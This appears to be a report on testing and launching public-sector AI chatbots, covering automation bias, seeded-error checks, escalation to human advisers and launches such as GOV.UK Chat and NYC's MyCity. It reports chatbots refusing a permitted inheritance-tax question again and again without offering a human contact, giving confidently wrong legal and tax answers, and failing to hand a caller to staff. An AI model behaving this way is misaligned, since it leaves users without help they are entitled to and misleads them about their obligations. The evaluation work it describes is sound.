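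National Debtline's advisers check AI-drafted letters confirming the advice they gave. Unlike Caddy's supervisors, they have spoken to the client themselves. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on two pilots that produced over 500 letters. Advisers judged more than 45% ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing. These figures also depend on the advisers' judgement, but advisers could compare each letter with a conversation they remembered.

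### Do staff notice when an answer is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Government Communications warns that reviewers need time and expertise as well as the authority to challenge the machine. In one of its hypothetical cases, a hiring manager must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. The scores and reasons look plausible, and she assumes her organisation wouldn't encourage her to use an untrustworthy tool, so she changes nothing. Some of GOV.UK Chat's early users trusted it for much the same reason.

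Expertise gives only limited protection against a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%.

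In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group graded 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these rates fell to 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced group graded most of the images incorrectly.

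Checking a benefits answer differs from reading an X-ray, and the evidence from government is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably helped. A benefits adviser will likewise catch more errors with the claimant's file open than by reading the draft alone.

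*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that presented the same kind of prediction as the work of either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in any of the three. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because their experiment came soon after a scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Participants could still have trusted the algorithm too much, even if they trusted it no more than the expert.

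Reviewers may also replace a good answer with a worse one. In its toolkit, Government Communications cites research on judges who reviewed algorithmic bail recommendations, reporting that 90% of their overrides introduced more bias. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. If Government Communications is referring to this paper, it has mistaken a share of judges for a share of overrides. The paper's finding is more useful to a pilot team because it suggests that reviewers differ a lot and that the team should measure each one's performance.

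Weak reviewers also distort the results of an internal pilot. Suppose advisers in the invented benefits service review 500 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error. If they catch 80% of the errors, they report 40, and the chatbot's apparent error rate is 8%. If they catch only 40%, they report 20, and the apparent rate falls to 4%, even though they have missed 30 errors instead of 10.

### What helps people catch errors?

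Some experimental evidence supports showing sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's replies to factual questions. People relied less on wrong replies when these came with sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong replies. A draft for an adviser should therefore link each statement to the page it came from, and probably doesn't need a paragraph defending the answer.

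Reviewers also need time, although more time alone may not be enough. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images of tissue. The specialists dropped a correct first estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

How people use the time may matter more. In *To Trust or to Think*, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for a meal with an AI system's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. An advice desk could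 use the first design for its riskiest questions. For example, an adviser could write down her own answer to a question about a deadline before she sees the draft. Doing this for every question would use up most of the time the drafts save.

The team can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting wrong drafts, called seeded errors. These may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people during long stretches when targets were rare. If a chatbot improves until only one draft in a hundred is wrong, its reviewers could become worse at finding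 the remaining errors.

Suppose the hypothetical team plants 40 wrong drafts and the advisers catch 24 of them, or 60%. In the 500 real drafts, they report 30 serious errors. Dividing 30 by 0.6 suggests there were about 50. With only 40 planted drafts, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from about 45% to 74%, so the real number could be about 41 to 67. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Specialists could write some that leave out a necessary fact, since those are probably the hardest to spot. The software must reveal a planted error as soon as the adviser approves it, before she passes it to a client.

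A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, because both can trust the software too much. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this on a simulated flight task in *Automation Bias and Errors*, published in 2000. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the software, and as likely to miss a problem that it hadn't flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but had no effect on the second. A missed escalation resembles the second kind, because nothing on the screen shows the adviser that anything is wrong. The second reviewer should therefore see the client's question and write an answer before seeing the draft or the first reviewer's verdict. Doing this for every answer would take too long, but a team could do it for a daily random sample.

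### What can staff users not show?

Staff know the official terms. An adviser types "mandatory reconsideration" where a claimant might type "they said no and I think they've got it wrong". Searching for the official term finds the right page, but the claimant's wording doesn't show which benefit they mean. An internal pilot can therefore overestimate both the chatbot's accuracy and the recall of its escalation triggers. Giving staff invented cases doesn't entirely solve this, because they may still translate the case into official language without noticing.

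Internal users are also seldom distressed about the question they are asking. In a poll reported in AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 32% of respondents who had sought free, independent advice in the UK did so because they couldn't solve the problem themselves, and 29% because of its effect on their mental health. AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) describes clients as often "overwhelmed, exhausted" by the time they reach an adviser. AdviceUK is campaigning for more funding for advice services, so it has a reason to stress the need for them, but any benefits adviser would probably recognise the description. People in that state may skip the second paragraph of an answer or leave an important fact out of their question.

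The biggest weakness of an internal pilot for testing escalation is that staff who get a poor answer can ask a colleague. They have no reason to press the button to reach a person, join the queue and prove their identity when someone at the next desk knows the answer. The pilot might record hardly any escalations, and a manager could take this as evidence that few people will need the advice desk.

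Staff are also unlikely to give up, because testing the chatbot is part of their job, and a pilot in which nobody gives up can't show where the public would. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports Citizens Advice research on people who tried to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser. Of these people, 49% felt stress or frustration, 44% had their problem delayed, and 14% gave up. The research covered services such as energy and banking, so the rates may differ for benefits.

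The team can reduce some of these problems by recruiting staff who know nothing about benefits, such as people from finance or IT, and telling them not to ask colleagues for help. These testers would use more ordinary words and might need the escalation path. They would be worse at noticing wrong answers, though, so a benefits specialist would need to read their transcripts.

### Four designs compared

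Teams can also open the chatbot to the public gradually. In shadow mode, the chatbot drafts answers to real questions from the public, but only staff see the drafts. A private beta is open to a limited number of invited users, and a limited public launch is open to anyone but covers only a few topics.

| Design | Who bears an error? | Whose questions does the team see? | Which parts of the path does it exercise? |
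|---|---|---|---|
| Internal pilot | Mostly staff, who lose time, but also a client if an adviser passes on a wrong answer | Those of staff, or clients' questions in an adviser's words | Triggers on staff questions; the handover, queue and desk only if the team rehearses them |
| Shadow mode | Almost nobody outside the agency, as long as advisers answer without relying on the draft | Those of people who contacted an adviser, in their own words | Triggers on first messages; no transfer or queue |
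| Private beta | Invited users | Those of people willing to take part, who may be more confident than most | The whole route, with few people in the queue |
| Public launch limited to a few topics | Any member of the public who uses it | Those of anyone who turns up, including people with questions outside the topics | The whole route at real opening hours, but with less traffic than a full launch |

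The largest gap in an internal pilot is that it doesn't show how the public describes its problems. In shadow mode, the team can see this without making anyone depend on the software's answers. The National Academies guide adds that, because the software and staff work on the same cases, an agency can compare their performance as they work, even if it never measured staff performance before.

Shadow mode works best on the first message of a conversation. If the chatbot would have asked the claimant whether her statement of reasons had arrived, nobody can know what she would have replied, because she sees only the adviser's messages. The team also has to keep the chatbot's draft hidden until the adviser has answered. Otherwise the adviser may copy its mistakes, and the comparison will make the chatbot look better than it is.

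Testing on past cases carries even less risk and can still reveal serious weaknesses. *Building better frontline services* describes Medguard, a research project that tested whether AI could find unsafe prescriptions in real NHS records. In 277 cases that experts reviewed, the AI found every known prescribing problem, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9%. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient's circumstances. A benefits chatbot could similarly recognise that a question is about a deadline but give advice that doesn't fit the claimant's case.

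In a private beta, people outside the agency depend on the escalation route for the first time, so the advice desk must be ready before the beta starts. The beta will not show whether the desk can cope with a full launch. If the invented service invited 1,000 people and each had two conversations over 20 working days, it would handle 2,000 conversations, as many as on one normal day. At the usual rate, the chatbot would escalate 180 of them, or nine a day. That is less than one an hour, so an adviser would nearly always be free, whereas a full launch would bring 18 an hour. About 60 of the 2,000 conversations would need a person, few enough for the team to read every one and follow it to the end.

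A limited public launch brings in people who would never volunteer for a trial. If the chosen topics made up a tenth of the invented service's traffic, the desk would receive about 18 escalations a day, too few to test how it copes with a busy morning. People will also ask about topics the chatbot doesn't cover. If it covers payment rates but not appeals, the Carer's Allowance claimant may ask about her rate first and mention tomorrow's deadline in her third message. She still needs an adviser, so the escalation path has to cover more topics than the chatbot does.

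## What should decide the move to public use, and what have launches shown?

A chatbot that did well in a pilot may still not be ready for the Carer's Allowance claimant. Before seeing any results, the team should agree how good they must be to justify a launch. Once a minister has announced a launch date, the team may be tempted to accept a recall of 93% even though it wanted 95%.

### Conditions for release

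The table gives one possible set of conditions for the invented benefits assistant. Like the desk's written specification, it separates what published guidance or policy supports from what is inferred.

| Condition | Entry for the invented service | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed before testing | No misses in 300 danger cases; at least 95% recall where a miss could cost someone a benefit or a deadline | Published in part: Notre Dame tells teams to set the standard first, and any harmful answer blocks launch. The numbers are inferred |
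| Whole route rehearsed | At least 54 of 60 testers who need a person get the right outcome | Inferred |
| Named person who signs | The head of benefits advice, who records the reasons | Published in part: UK transparency records and Australian policy name a responsible person. Choosing the head of advice is inferred |
| Limited topics and users | Payment rates and deadlines only; 200 conversations a day for 20 working days | Published in part: the National Academies guide discusses pilots before full deployment. The limits are inferred |
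| Staffed desk | Two advisers for the limited launch; five, with three in reserve, before opening fully | Inferred; UK guidance requires only that users know how to contact a human |
| Live monitoring | Someone reads every conversation in the limited launch, then a daily sample | Published in part: the UK AI Playbook calls for regular checks of the live tool. The amount is inferred |
| Withdrawal | One missed danger case closes the chatbot until the team has fixed and retested it; long queues two days running stop new users joining | Published in part: US agencies must stop high-impact AI that doesn't comply. These thresholds are inferred |

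The guidance supports most of these conditions in outline but sets no numerical thresholds, so a department could set a required recall of only 60% before testing, meet it, and launch.

The head of benefits advice should sign off on the launch because the advice desk will have to help anyone the chatbot fails. The product team usually gets the credit for a launch but doesn't have to handle that extra work. But the head of advice might refuse any launch that would bring in more work, so an independent reviewer inside the agency, like the one M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, could check the decision.

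Passing the rehearsal still leaves a lot of doubt about the true success rate. If 54 of 60 testers get the right outcome, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 80% to 95%. At the bottom of that range, 12 of the 60 people who need an adviser each day would go without help. With a tenth of the traffic and the usual mix of questions, only about six people a day would need an adviser, and one or two might go without. The team could phone those people the same afternoon if the service had asked users for a number at the start.

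The limited launch is also the last stage at which one person can read every conversation. At two minutes each, reading 200 conversations a day takes 400 minutes, a full working day. After 20 days the team would have read 4,000 conversations, about 120 of them from people who needed an adviser. If the chatbot had escalated 114 of those 120, its recall would again be 95%, with an interval of 90% to 98%, this time based on real users.

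The desk needs two advisers even at this scale. With about 18 escalations a day and one adviser, Erlang C gives a mean wait of about four minutes, but 21% of users would wait more than five minutes. A second adviser would cut that share to about 2%.

After a full launch, reading a daily sample of conversations is a slow way to notice that the chatbot has become worse. Suppose its recall falls from 95% to 80%, so that it misses 12 people a day instead of three. If someone reads 100 of the roughly 1,800 conversations that the chatbot did not escalate, there is only a 49% chance that the sample includes any of the 12. Rerunning the 300 labelled test cases every night would reveal the fall by the next morning, because the score would drop from about 285 to 240. But the rerun only detects changes in the chatbot. If the public has started asking about a new benefit, the old test cases won't cover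 those questions, so the team needs both checks.

Closing the chatbot is easy during a limited launch, when it has few enough users for the desk to handle. It is much harder once 2,000 people a day rely on it, so the team should test the off switch and the reserve advisers before giving more people access.

### How GOV.UK Chat reached the public

GOV.UK Chat became public in stages. After testing it internally and with a first group of invited users, the Government Digital Service (GDS) started a larger web pilot in 2024, which had 10,136 users. GDS then gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK app through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps. They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. This was a sensible way to test the chatbot on a small screen, but it couldn't cover the Android version, which has its own accessibility faults.

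In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The Government Digital Service lists 45 survey responses for the app study, and the percentages are consistent with 33 and 29 people out of 45. If the sample was 45, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 59% to 84%, which doesn't account for bias in who chose to respond.

In March 2026, GDS wrote that the findings had made it confident enough to open access more widely. It published the chatbot's accuracy and answer rate, along with these survey results, but not the scores that would have stopped the launch. It must have had some standard, because it had judged accuracy too low after the first invited pilot. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot met a target or GDS decided afterwards that 90% was enough.

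The soft launch began on 26 March. Anyone with the app could use the chatbot, but GDS didn't advertise it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions. GDS's launch announcement reports the same level of performance as in its recent pilot. Not advertising is a good way to limit traffic without turning anyone away, and it let GDS see how people used the tool without being recruited.

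It was also a very small test of how the chatbot might affect the rest of government. The 15,000 questions averaged about 300 a day, while HMRC alone takes about 100,000 calls a day, according to Computer Weekly. Even if one user in ten had then phoned a department, the extra calls would not have noticeably affected any call centre.

### The handover that some users wanted

During the pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. Government Digital Service acknowledged that the service didn't support this. It didn't report how many people wanted it, although it had reviewed thousands of questions and could probably have estimated the number. For a department deciding how many advisers to provide, the difference between 1% and 10% of users would matter more than almost anything else in the findings.

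GDS planned to meet this need eventually. In December 2025 it listed handover to departments as something to explore. In March it said it was "working on" connecting users to the right person within the same interface over the longer term. At the launch in May, it again planned to explore how the chatbot could help people who need to contact a department directly.

The Government Digital Service has probably not yet built the handover from GOV.UK Chat to human advisers. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, its post of 19 August 2026, doesn't mention advisers or handover. The post describes a tool that answers only from GOV.UK guidance, and the first improvement it lists is helping people to ask their first question, particularly those who have hardly used AI.

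Readers' comments under GDS's posts suggest that some people will use any text box to try to reach a person. One reader gave a passport number and a visa application number, which the published version omits, and asked someone to check a problem with an e-visa. Another couldn't verify his identity with Companies House, the company register. A third wanted a letter about aid for his children, and the communications team asked which service he meant so that it could suggest a contact. They may not have been using GOV.UK Chat, but like the pilot users, they needed a person who could look up their case.

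*Support GOV.UK Chat*, a page for GDS's technical staff, mentions a separate web interface that departments use to test the chatbot. If GDS added a transfer to a human there first, the DWP could try it with its own advisers before any claimant saw it.

### Was it reasonable to launch without one?

There is a good case for launching without a handover to staff. The tool restates public guidance, many people need nothing more, and some pilot users said it saved them a phone call. Waiting for every department to staff a chat desk would have delayed those answers, perhaps for years. The government also promises, in its press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, that helplines will remain available to people who need them. A claimant who gets no help from the chatbot can still ring the DWP.

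But the same press release promotes the tool as "removing the need to call helplines", and cites unidentified research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even on that estimate, at least half the callers would still need other help, and an answer doesn't always solve the caller's problem.

ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) finds it unclear whether the government intends the chatbot to add to other forms of contact or replace them. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told The Times that the aim was to free up call centre time. LBC reported that, when asked about staffing, he said headcount was a matter for the spending review and individual departments, and was not the purpose of the tool. His answer is fair, since he doesn't run the call centres, but it also means he can't promise how long people will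 wait on the phone.

An open helpline helps only people who realise they need it. The claimant who reads the one-month rule and decides she can wait won't ring anyone. So the argument for launching without a handover depends on the chatbot either being right or making its limits obvious, and the critics' tests are relevant to both.

### What did the critics test?

Accounts differ on how the chatbot answered Dan Neidle's childcare question. LBC quotes it as saying that "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", which is wrong. A Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025) confirms the £100,000 threshold, which applies to each person and not to the household. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that the chatbot said no upper limit affected the person "at that level". That reply would be easier to defend, but it still omits the threshold when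 answering someone whose income is close to it.

He also asked whether he had to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot replied that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling or giving away assets. An ordinary seller would have found that harder to work out than the original question. Neidle called the reply "stupid" because a MacBook isn't subject to capital gains tax.

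The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, told National Technology News that it disputed Neidle's framing and that the chatbot had given appropriate responses (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). That is hard to accept if LBC reported the wording of the childcare reply correctly.

Murray went further, claiming that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right about some helplines, since Canadian tax agents did badly on the general questions auditors asked them. But LBC reports no accuracy figure for British advisers, and a fair comparison would require asking the chatbot and the advisers the same questions. An adviser can also ask about the caller's other income before answering.

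The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried a wider range of tax questions in May 2026. Besides the good answer on bank interest, LITRG describes two that worried it. When someone asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, the chatbot said it would not. This was wrong because tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. Mistakes on this subject can be very expensive. A fixed rule for gifts of property would have sent the question to a person, or at least triggered a warning, regardless of the model's confidence in its answer.

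In the second question, a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". That is correct if the pension is the only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income. The reply then suggested checking this and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG was concerned that people might stop reading after the first line. The chatbot could have avoided this problem simply by asking about other income.

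DSIT's published reply addressed Neidle's questions, not LITRG's. LITRG doesn't say how many questions it asked, and people who test a chatbot to write about it tend to choose hard cases. These examples therefore show that serious errors happen, but can't show how often.

Which? reported the clearest sign of a missing trigger. Its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On her third attempt, it said that its response hadn't met the content guidelines and told her to rephrase. She did, and it refused again. The chatbot may well have been right to decline, since it isn't supposed to give tax advice, but it refused the same person several times on one subject, and Which? mentions no offer of a helpline or an adviser. A simple count of refusals could have triggered a phone number by the third one, without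 a handover.

The user carries most of the risk when an answer is wrong. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if the user's reliance on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a penalty, because the app keeps telling people to check the guidance. LITRG still advises users to take screenshots.

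### How do other launches compare?

A chatbot can give a wrong answer, fail to recognise that a user needs a human, or recognise this but fail to complete the handover. Each fault needs a different repair, and press reports tend to focus on wrong answers. The table lists the three faults separately for six services.

| Service | Human route | Wrong answers | Missing trigger | Failure after a trigger |
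|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Separate helplines | Yes, one disputed by DSIT | Yes, after repeated refusals | No transfer exists to fail |
| America.gov | Directions to services | Not the main complaint | Not tested | Not tested |
| Singapore's chat.gov.sg | Separate helplines and officers | None reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Canada's AI Answers | None described in the trial | About one in twenty | Not measured | Not measured |
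| New York's MyCity | Not part of the published tests | Yes, several serious ones | Not tested | Not tested |
| US Social Security phone agent | Staff on the same line | Stock answers that missed the question | Yes, in one reported call | None reported in that call |

"Not tested" is the most common entry. A reporter can check an answer against the law in a few minutes, but to check the route to a human, they need a real problem and have to wait for someone to solve it.

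#### America.gov

The US government opened America.gov on 29 September 2026. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* describes a tool for finding public information, with transactions such as passport applications and Medicare enrolment planned for next year. An executive order makes it the single point of entry for the online services it covers. Someone whose passport application fails halfway will need more than directions to a website, so a way to reach a person should be ready before transactions begin.

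Most early coverage was about politics. On the first day, the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's claims. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that the chatbot gave a factual answer to a question about fraud in the 2020 election on 29 September but refused to answer it the next day. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* adds that the chatbot stopped giving an estimate of how many people would lose health insurance under a new law.

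Its headline states a cause that nobody has established. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. Cameron reports in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims* that the two agencies operating it didn't respond to requests for comment. The reports don't fully agree on what changed. One describes the chatbot refusing to answer a question about inflation, and another describes it answering one directly the same day, though the questions were worded differently.

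Whatever the cause, a chatbot's behaviour can change overnight, so a release decision based on one day's version may not hold the next. In its new refusals, the chatbot invited users to ask about a programme, benefit or form instead, and offered official sources. None of the reports describes what happened when somebody asked to speak to a person.

The privacy policy also says the site doesn't keep messages. This protects users, but it probably prevents the agencies from searching old conversations for people who needed help. The agencies could still test the chatbot with invented cases, or ask users for permission to keep a sample.

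#### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's chat.gov.sg entered its final phase before release on 3 July 2026. It answers in the country's four official languages and draws on official websites. The agencies responsible say in CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* that the chatbot doesn't replace helplines or officers, and that complicated or personal questions still need a real conversation. They state these limits more clearly than most governments do, but they don't explain how the chatbot recognises such questions or how users get from the chat to an officer. They call the early response encouraging but give no figures, and it is too soon to expect many.

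The Canadian Digital Service published more in *AI Answers* (2025), which describes a 19-day trial with 1,227 user sessions on the page where people sign in to government accounts. Experts checked 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English, 94% in French, and no harmful answers. If their review of harm covered the same 800, up to about 0.4% of answers could still be harmful, or around 11 harmful answers a day at 3,000 questions a day.

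The service blocks questions containing personal information, as GOV.UK Chat does. During the trial, the team also cut the maximum question length from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. This probably improved the answers, but people with complicated problems also write long questions. Someone explaining a refusal letter, a missing statement and a deadline would quickly reach the limit. The team could have offered them a phone number at that point. For very short questions, it offered a search instead.

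Of the people who gave feedback, 22% said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. The Canadian Digital Service doesn't say how many responses it received or describe any way to transfer users to an adviser. Some people visit a sign-in page because they are locked out of their accounts, and guidance alone won't get all of them back in. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for the service's answers than for leaving out human advisers.

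#### New York City

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are generally illegal in the city. A business owner who believed one of these answers had no reason to ask to speak to a person. Lawyers could have listed tips and housing discrimination in advance as subjects that need a fixed, approved reply.

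The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and then-mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026, nearly two years after the first reports, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down, calling it unusable and citing the money the city would save. If the city had agreed on a withdrawal condition at the start, it would have had to decide in the first week whether to shut the chatbot down or fix its answers and carry on.

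#### The Social Security phone agent

The US Social Security Administration put an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. KFF Health News described a father who called that year on his son's behalf with an unusual question about how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving him stock answers to more common questions, and pressing keys on his phone did nothing. He reached a staff member only when the software seemed to malfunction.

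The agent's stock answers may all have been accurate, but it failed to transfer the caller despite his repeated attempts and his use of the keypad. Since staff were available to take the call, hiring more of them wouldn't have helped him as a working "press 0" would have.

Former officials told KFF that the agency had tested the agent under the previous administration and held it back. The agency's new leaders released it and praised the results. Unless the agency publishes what it tested and what it required, outsiders can't tell whether the agent had improved or the standard had dropped.
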